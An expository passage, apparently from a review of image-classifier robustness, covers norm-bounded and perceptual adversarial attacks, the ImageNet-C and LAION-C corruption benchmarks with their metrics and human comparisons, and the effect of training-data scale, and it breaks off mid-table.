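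The evidence that robust training makes real models worse in this way is limited. At ε = 0.4, people relabelled 37 of the automatic digits. An undefended network agreed with the new labels on 51% of them, compared with 16% for a network trained with PGD at 0.3 and 8% for Binary-ABS, another robust design. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33% and the PGD-trained one on 0%, a difference of only seven images out of 21. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network also scored 0% on the L∞ digits.

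A better test compared networks that differed only in the ε used for training, from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training ε rose, and even a network trained at about 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The benefit of training hardly extends beyond the training ε. A network trained at 0.3 got 92% of digits right under an ordinary attack at 0.3 but 7% at 0.4. The harm reached larger changes, since a network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to miss label changes at 0.3 and above.

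### From digits to photographs

Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 77/255 and 102/255, roughly 19 and 25 times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. The digit images prove that a perturbation within a norm limit can change the correct label, but not that this happens at the sizes people use on photographs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got a then-record 73.71% of the 10,000 test images right under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, each labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of these four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

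By that rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, no longer matched their labels. For 39% of these, the classifier and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to label.

If people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%, so a classifier that saw exactly as people do would score about 90% on this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how accuracy grows with model size and data, and the predicted accuracy levelled off near 90% too. Removing the invalid images raises their classifier's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

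The three labellers were a small panel and, as members of the research team, not very independent. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these tiny images, so some of the missing 10% reflects hard images rather than the attack. But AutoAttack searches for perturbations that fool a classifier, and a search for ones within 8/255 that change human labels would presumably find more such changes.

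The same false assumption raises the scores of MNIST classifiers that ignore a real change and lowers the scores of CIFAR-10 classifiers that notice one. The CIFAR-10 penalty probably grows as models improve, because they make fewer of the easy errors that people don't share. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes something similar for a different defence at 8/255, where successful attacks "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, though this is an impression rather than a count.

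The evidence for ImageNet is much thinner. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which small L2 perturbations misled people on full-size ImageNet pictures, more easily when the attacked network was robust. Tramèr and colleagues cite an L∞ perturbation that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes, but the perturbation's size, 16/255, is four times the RobustBench limit.

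Studies in which people label ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255 are hard to find. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recruited 330 people to look at images attacked at limits from 1/255 to 8/255, but asked them whether an image had been perturbed, not what it showed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) discusses attacks that alter a picture heavily without changing the classifier's answer, some of them tested at ImageNet scale. That is close to excessive invariance, but the changes are large by design, so they are not evidence about perturbations limited to 4/255.

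### Can ε be set small enough?

A defender of norm bounds can reply that this shows only that some bounds were too loose. The test labels stay correct as long as ε is smaller than the smallest perturbation that would change the right answer for any test image.

The logic is sound, and 4/255 may well be small enough for most ImageNet photographs, though this is a guess until somebody asks people to label them. A strict guarantee is harder to get, because one ε has to suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others. In ImageNet, where a third of the validation photographs have more than one valid label, the smallest change that alters the label people choose could be close to zero for some pictures. A strict guarantee would require removing those pictures first, as Bartoldson's group did with its 727.

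A small ε can keep the labels correct, but it also leaves most harmless changes outside the test. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which gave an L2 distance of 19. Brightening the original photograph by 20/255 gave a distance of about 30, so any L2 limit that allows this harmless change also allows the pineapple. An L∞ limit does exclude the pineapple, because the swap changes some colour values by a large part of their range, but at 4/255 or 8/255 it also excludes the brightening.

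### Measuring distance inside a network

Another repair keeps the limit but replaces the pixel norm with a distance closer to human perception. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual choice, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS runs two images through a trained network, such as the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and compares their activations, the numbers that the network's internal layers compute. Each layer produces a list of activations for every position in the image, with one number for each feature the layer has learned to detect.

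LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the lists for the two images, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ over positions ‖wₗ ⊙ (a − a₀)‖²

Here a and a₀ are the scaled lists for the two images, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, and wₗ contains the weights, which Zhang et al. fitted to human judgements of similarity.

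Suppose a position has two features, both with weight 1, and its original activations are (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If an edit changes the activations to (4, 3), they scale to (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If another edit doubles the original activations to (6, 8), they still scale to (0.6, 0.8) and contribute nothing, because scaling removes their overall strength and keeps only the ratio between the features.

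When people chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, distances based on classification networks matched a typical person's choice 67 to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for L2 and 73.9% for another person. LPIPS also exaggerates small movements less than pixel norms do. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG.

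### Attacking and training under a perceptual limit

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) lets the attacker submit any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Its version of LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum, so its distance limits are not on the same scale as the figures above.

Under L∞, the best small step follows the sign of the gradient. Under LPIPS, the size of a step depends on how far it moves the activations, which varies with direction. The first attack, Perceptual PGD, approximates this effect with a matrix J, which records how each activation responds to each pixel. It then looks for the step δ that raises the loss most while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ below a set step size. This favors pixel changes that raise the classifier's loss a lot but add little LPIPS distance. Because J is too large to invert, the attack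 approximates the step. It also approximates the projection back within the LPIPS limit.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered image and L is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lands outside, for up to five rounds, with a final projection if it still hasn't come back.

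Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with a faster version of LPA as the attack. The distance measure can use either a separate AlexNet or the network being trained. In the second case, the set of allowed perturbations changes as the network learns.

The main test used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and five attacks not used in PAT training: L∞, L2, one that alters the data inside a JPEG file, one that bends the image slightly (StAdv) and one that recolours it (ReColorAdv). An image counts in the third column only if the classifier labels it correctly under all five.

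| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under all five attacks | Accuracy under LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

This is a real gain in breadth, but the best PAT network is less robust to the L∞ attack than the network trained against it, with 45.0% accuracy compared with 55.7%. LPA, in the last column, still defeats every model almost completely. Either the classifiers are still very fragile to changes that people would hardly notice, or the limit allows changes that people do notice.

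To find out what changes people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original picture and an altered version for one second each, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the average AlexNet-based distance. Because this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, it doesn't show that the distance is reliable for any single picture. The workers also didn't say what the pictures showed. If people can't tell an altered picture from its original, it has surely kept its label, but at looser limits, where people do see a difference, we are again only assuming that it has.

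The main objection is that the distance comes from a neural network, which can be fooled. An imperceptible perturbation may change the activations a lot, so that the limit excludes a change it should allow. A visible change may also barely affect the activations, so that the limit admits images that look different and may even belong to another class. Theis's warning about measures of realism applies here too, because an attacker's optimiser will search for these errors.

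The study partly addresses this, because its sample included images from LPA and Perceptual PGD, which both search under an LPIPS limit, and the correlation still held. But those attacks search for classification errors. A harder test would search directly for the most visible change, or for a change in the true class, at a fixed LPIPS distance.

Building the distance on a better classifier does not always bring it closer to human judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human judgements of similarity better. But later work by Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), found that better classifiers can match them less well. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, the older AlexNet matched people's answers slightly better than the more accurate ResNet-50.

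## ImageNet-C: visible distortions with no attacker

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by distorting the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in ways that a camera, the weather or a file format might, and published the results as a fixed test set. They set no limit on how much pixel values may change, and the programs that distort the photographs never run a classifier to search for errors. Every model is therefore tested on the same images, and its score measures average-case robustness. In ImageNet-UA, a later benchmark, an attacker chooses the details of each distortion.

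### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The benchmark has fifteen corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the uneven arrival of light particles), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
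| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 distorted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all.

Pixelation is one of the simplest corruptions. The program shrinks a photograph and enlarges it again, without any random step. If it shrinks 224 × 224 pixels to 56 × 56, for instance, each block of 4 × 4 pixels in the result has roughly a single colour. The smaller the intermediate image, the more detail disappears.

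Fog does involve chance. The program draws a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics that works roughly as follows:

1. Give each corner of a square grid a value.
2. Set the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random amount.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its nearest neighbours plus a random amount.
4. Repeat this on the four smaller squares, with smaller random amounts, until every pixel has a value.

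ImageNet-C simulates fog with a pattern generated in rounds. The early rounds create large banks of fog and the later ones add wisps. Each photograph gets its own pattern, and blending it in whitens the photograph unevenly.

The paper describes the five severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". It shows a frog under impulse noise at all five levels but gives no numerical settings or rule for choosing them, so readers need the published code to find the exact strengths. It also doesn't describe any matching of levels across corruptions, such as setting level 3 of fog and level 3 of blur so that people are equally likely to err on both. The distortion is usually obvious at the top level, and Fazlija and colleagues use such images as attention checks when they ask people whether a picture looks modified.

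Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may train on any other images, crop and mirror them, and add other distortions, such as uniform noise. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles distortions that weren't in its training data, and earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur helped little with other kinds. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning a model: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed colour saturation.

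### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Write E(s, c) for a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares it with that of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern era of image classification:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

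Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. A classifier that gets 50% wrong on both would have a corruption error of 88 for brightness, which is mediocre, and 54 for impulse noise, which is good. The division also makes errors count for more where AlexNet did well. Getting one more image in a hundred right lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and by 1.1 for impulse noise.

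A classifier can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything. The relative corruption error is meant to isolate the damage done by the corruption, so it subtracts the error rate on clean images at every severity:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ ( E(s, c) − E_clean ) / Σₛ ( E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean )

The relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen corruptions. It can improve for a bad reason, as in the invented example below. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses one corruption, with error rates already averaged over the five severities.

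| Classifier (invented) | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet stand-in | 40% | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| A | 20% | 60% | 60/80 = 75 | 40/40 = 100 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 60/80 = 75 | 30/40 = 75 |
| C | 36% | 64% | 64/80 = 80 | 28/40 = 70 |

B has the same accuracy as A on corrupted images and lower accuracy on clean ones, yet its relative score is 25 points better. C is less accurate than A on both, but it has the best relative score of all because its accuracy started lower and had less room to fall.

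This also happens with real networks, though the effect is smaller. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced a ResNet-50 with a DenseNet-121, the relative mCE improved from 105.0 to 92.8, while the clean error rose from 23.9% to 25.6%. Given AlexNet's published error rates, the rise in clean error alone accounts for about 5.5 of the 12.2 points of improvement. The rest is a real gain, since the ordinary mCE also fell, from 76.7 to 73.4. The relative mCE is therefore useful only when reported with the clean error and the ordinary mCE.

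### From AlexNet to ResNet, and the scores that followed

The first tests covered well-known networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
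| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The mCE fell as networks improved, but the relative mCE didn't. Converted back into error rates, the scores show that AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. Both have similar increases in error from clean to corrupted images, 35 points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of progress had made classifiers more accurate but had hardly changed their robustness to corruption.

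Some changes did help. ResNeXt-50 is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images but combines more parallel features in each layer. Its mCE was 68.2, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50, and its relative mCE was 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2 and 80.1. Boosting local contrast before classification lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 74.5. Removing noise before classification raised it to 82.1, probably because the filter also slightly blurred images with other corruptions.

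By 2021, new training methods had lowered a ResNet-50's mCE to about 61 without changing the network's design. These scores are now out of date, but they matter for judging the benchmark because researchers used ImageNet-C to measure the success of some of these methods.

### Do the fifteen corruptions represent natural distortion?

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. The mCE, however, weights all corruptions equally apart from the AlexNet adjustment, so frosted glass counts as much as a change of brightness. The paper doesn't report how often either degrades real photographs. A low mCE is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate on any particular camera.

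All fifteen corruptions are also synthetic. JPEG compression and pixelation are the same operations that degrade real image files, but most of the others are imitations. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while ImageNet-C's fog is a diamond-square pattern that doesn't depend on distance. It can be thick over a dog's nose and thin over the hills behind, so a given foggy image may not be one that real fog could produce.

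The paper reports no experiment in which people labelled the corrupted photographs, so the labels inherited from the original images were not checked. At low severities, the old label surely still holds for nearly all images that were labelled correctly to begin with. At the highest severity, people may be unable to recognise some images, and a classifier's failure on those would not show that it is worse than people. The paper calls the networks of its time "decidedly subhuman", but it bases this on earlier comparisons of people and networks under noise and blur, not on ImageNet-C itself.

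#### Overlapping corruptions

The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C were not chosen by an objective rule. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) criticizes corruption benchmarks in general for this and proposes testing a selection by measuring how much its corruptions overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network robust to the other.

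The overlapping score for two corruptions is calculated by training three copies of a network: one on clean images, one on an equal mix of clean images and images with corruption 1, and one on an equal mix of clean images and images with corruption 2. Each copy's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Suppose robustness to corruption 2 is 0.5 for the copy trained on clean images, 0.9 for the copy trained on corruption 2, and 0.8 for the copy trained on corruption 1. Training on corruption 1 then gives 0.3 of a possible gain of 0.4, or 75%. If the same calculation in the other direction gives 25%, the overlapping score is the average, 0.5. A score of 1 means either corruption can replace the other in training, and a negative result counts as 0.

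Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a hundred ImageNet classes and two network designs that gave very similar results. The corruptions that damage fine texture (the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap substantially. Three noises, four blurs and pixelation make up eight of the fifteen corruptions, so when a method helps with fine texture, the benchmark counts much the same improvement many times.

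They then looked for corruptions that overlap with none of the fifteen and found two. "Border" paints a band 10 to 45 pixels wide around the edge of the picture in a single shade. "Obstruction" covers a random square, 50 to 120 pixels wide, with a single shade. The table shows corruption errors for an ordinary ResNet-50 and four trained to be more robust. The mCE column is a weighted average of the next two columns.

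| Training method | mCE (approximate) | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| With photographs restyled as paintings (SIN+IN) | 70 | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| With blends of randomly altered copies (AugMix) | 66 | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| With noise optimised to mislead the network (ANT) | 64 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
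| With images distorted by another network (DeepAugment) | 61 | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods gain more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. ANT, for example, gains 21 points on the eight and 5 on the seven. DeepAugment has the best mCE but does worst on both new corruptions, worse even than the ordinary network. A thumb over part of the lens is at least as common as frosted glass, so this is a serious gap in the benchmark's coverage. The argument that the benchmark is unbalanced is weaker, because it assumes that resisting seven kinds of noise and blur should count for about as much as resisting one change of lighting. Noise and blur may reasonably count for more in some uses, such as cameras for dark warehouses.

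#### Training that resembles the test

The rule against training on the corruptions is hard to apply because ordinary training already alters images. AutoAugment, for instance, is a popular method that applies automatically chosen edits to the training images. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used its default CIFAR-10 settings and learned only afterwards that these include changes to brightness and contrast, two of the fifteen corruptions. They said their CIFAR-10 scores were therefore not comparable with other people's, but they could still compare their own two models, which had trained on the same edits. The model that kept less information about each image in its internal representation had an mCE of 52.0, against 61.2 for the other.

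That was an accident, and there are probably others that nobody reported. Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some augmentations improve ImageNet-C scores only because they resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. Part of the improvement from 77 to 61 may therefore have come from making the training images more like the test images, which the rule was meant to prevent.

#### Different versions of the test

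Fischer and Alemi also note that researchers use slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. They took their images and AlexNet error rates from another group's earlier paper. Using a different AlexNet changes the mCE of every other model. If a classifier gets 60% of corrupted images wrong, its score is 75 when AlexNet gets 80% wrong and 73 when AlexNet gets 82% wrong. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean little unless both used the same files and the same baseline. Fischer and Alemi also report the plain average error, which doesn't depend on the AlexNet baseline.

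### LAION-C and the web-trained classifier

Classifiers in 2019 had mostly trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, so noise and blur were new to them. Many classifiers now train on billions of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar distortions. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar images.

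They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the photograph with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random rectangles sideways, misaligns the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of its area.
- **Geometric shapes** scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the picture.
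- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels, and here the researchers do state how they chose them. Accuracy should fall from nearly perfect at the lowest level to chance at the highest, either for people or for ViT-B, a mid-sized classifier. They applied the distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 images. They removed photographs showing an object from a second class, so LAION-C avoids much of the ambiguity that ImageNet-C inherits.

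Nineteen students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best human" row therefore combines top scores from different students, not the results of one person. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five levels, and guessing would give 6.25%.

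| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
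| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L are large classifiers trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general chatbots from 2024 that newer models have replaced, so their rows are weak evidence of how today's chatbots perform.

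The best classifiers roughly match the best people on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images and do far better on the other three types. Li and colleagues read this as a reversal from a few years earlier, when people easily beat every model on distorted images.

The comparison makes the models look better than it should. At the highest level, stickers hide nearly 92% of the object and shapes hide 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models then rely on what remains of the background, such as water behind a boat. If the boat itself can't be seen, a person's wrong answer isn't a failure of recognition. Many of the most distorted LAION-C pictures probably have no true label, but the benchmark still scores models against the label of the original photograph, which nobody can make out any more. The time limit also applied only to the people.

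Models have become more accurate on distorted images, but their mistakes still differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were both right or both wrong on the same image, and compared this with the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. The models scored between 0 and about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

#### How unfamiliar is LAION-C?

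Li and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. The first is that LAION-C is harder. Many models score about equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their LAION-C scores vary widely and are often much lower. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, though, because an object that is nine-tenths covered is hard to recognise even when the covering is familiar.

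The other comparison is better evidence. It ran each set of images through a network trained on captioned pictures and compared the statistics of the network's internal features, using the Fréchet Inception Distance. LAION-C was about 70 from the LAION collection, and ImageNet-C was about 40. So LAION-C is further from the images that web-trained models learn from, though the distance doesn't measure how many noisy or foggy pictures a given model has seen.

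To check that the distorted images still contain usable information, the team trained ViT-H further on 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for shapes and stickers, but both show a gain. The experiment also shows that LAION-C would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it, and the team asks them not to.

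ImageNet-C can still help to choose between two modern classifiers for ordinary noisy photographs. Among 40 models that got at least 60% of ImageNet-C right, the two benchmarks ranked about 83% of pairs in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.66). But a high ImageNet-C score is no longer good evidence that a web-trained classifier will cope with a distortion that wasn't in its training data.

### What more training data buys

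In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six families of altered images: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions. They call all six families attacks, although none involves searching for changes that fool a particular classifier.

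Their ImageNet-C test covers 19 corruptions, the original fifteen plus the four extras, on random samples of 100,000 images. They report the relative loss of accuracy instead of the mCE. A classifier that falls from 80% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so it scores 25%. The last two columns of the table show these scores converted back to ordinary accuracies.

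| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Relative loss, all severities | Accuracy, all severities | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 86.7% | 9.6% | 78% | 70% |
| BEiT-L | 14 million | 87.2% | 12.8% | 76% | 65% |
| CLIP-EVA02-L | 2 billion | 77.4% | 15.4% | 65% | 54% |
| SwinV2-L | 14 million | 87.2% | 16.4% | 73% | 62% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 74.1% | 16.7% | 62% | 48% |
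| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.0% | 39.3% | 49% | 28% |

DINOv2-G had the smallest relative loss of the 36 models. At the highest severity, it classifies 70% of images correctly, compared with 28% for ResNet-50. The relative loss has the same weakness as the relative mCE. By this measure, CLIP-EVA02-L appears slightly more robust than SwinV2-L, but it classifies fewer corrupted images correctly because its clean accuracy is lower.

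Across all six families, relative loss was about 3.2 points lower for models with ten times more training data and about 13.4 points lower for models ten times larger. But large models usually train on large collections. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of model size fell only to 12.5. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so these are correlations, not the results of a controlled experiment. Still, they are evidence against the idea that more web images are enough by themselves. DINOv2-G is about the same size as SigLIP2-SO400 and trained on less than a hundredth as many images, yet it loses much less accuracy. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest this is partly because its training images were carefully selected.

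They also found that more training data helped much less on ImageNet-C than on paintings and sketches. They attribute this to training collections typically lacking noise, blur and weather effects. Li and colleagues searched one collection and did find such images, which is better evidence than an inference from how much more data helps. But neither group counted how common these images are. If they make up a tiny share of the web, both findings could be right.

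### Geometric masks and six human raters

The geometric masks are semi-transparent patterns laid over the whole photograph, similar to those in some CAPTCHAs. For each of the 36 models, the most damaging alteration in the study was one of these masks. With a pattern of circles at an opacity of 140 on a scale of 0 to 255, ResNet-50 lost 99.6% of its accuracy and DINOv2-G lost 26.6%. On ImageNet-C at its highest severity, they lost 65.4% and 19.0%.

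These losses count as failures only if people can still recognize what the pictures show. Zimmerli and colleagues tested this for a different mask, a seven-by-seven grid of nested hexagons. Six people labelled 25 photographs at each of four mask opacities, choosing among ten very distinct classes with no time limit. The models chose among the same ten classes on a larger set of photographs.

| | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
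|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, further trained on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Most people can still identify the image under the mask, but an ordinary ResNet-50 usually can't. The paper's own figures contradict its broader claim that people were more robust than the models at every opacity. Three models beat the human average at opacity 64, and the specially trained ResNet-50 also beat it at 96. People were clearly ahead only at 128, where they gave 140 correct answers out of 150. The test also left out DINOv2-G, which lost 18.3% of its accuracy under this mask on the full set of 1,000 classes, compared with 60.2% for the smaller DINOv2-B.

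The further training put a simpler mask of triangles, at opacity 64, on half of the training images. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hexagon mask at opacity 128 from 26.2% to 87.2%, even though the network had not trained on hexagons. The training also helped with other shapes, spacings and rotations in the same colours, but much less with masks in new colours. A high score on one distortion can thus depend on a detail, such as colour, that is easy to leave out when describing what the classifier has learned to ignore.

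The human result also covers less than the models' results. People did not have to tell two breeds of terrier apart through a grid of hexagons, which is much harder than telling a church from a parachute. DINOv2-B misclassified only 13.5% of the masked pictures when it had ten classes to choose from, but lost 60.2% of its accuracy with a thousand. Some of those thousand-class errors may be on pictures that people would also get wrong.

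## Whether robustness to noise and robustness to attack go together

ImageNet-C distorts photographs without regard to the classifier, while the PGD attack searches for a change that fools the classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both tests measure the same errors. If a classifier sometimes fails on a photograph with random noise added, it usually also fails on an image very close to the clean photograph. The argument works well for noise but not for fog and contrast, where adversarial training can make a classifier much less accurate.

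### The distance to the nearest error

Gaussian noise changes each colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the noise doesn't change the true label, and a flat boundary separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Let d be the L2 distance from the clean photograph to that boundary.

Write w for the direction that leads straight to the boundary, as a list of 150,528 numbers whose squares sum to 1, and η for the noise. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when its movement in that direction, Σ wᵢηᵢ, exceeds d. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and its standard deviation here is σ × √(Σ wᵢ²) = σ. The number of colour values drops out. The error rate μ is therefore

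μ = P( Σ wᵢηᵢ > d ) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39, because it combines the changes to all 150,528 colour values. The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

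The noise is long because it moves a little in every direction, and nearly all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary. On average, it moves only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can instead make the whole change along w. In three dimensions, there would be few parallel directions to avoid, and a typical noise vector would have length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary.

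The distance also grows very slowly as errors become rarer. The table uses σ = 0.1 throughout.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
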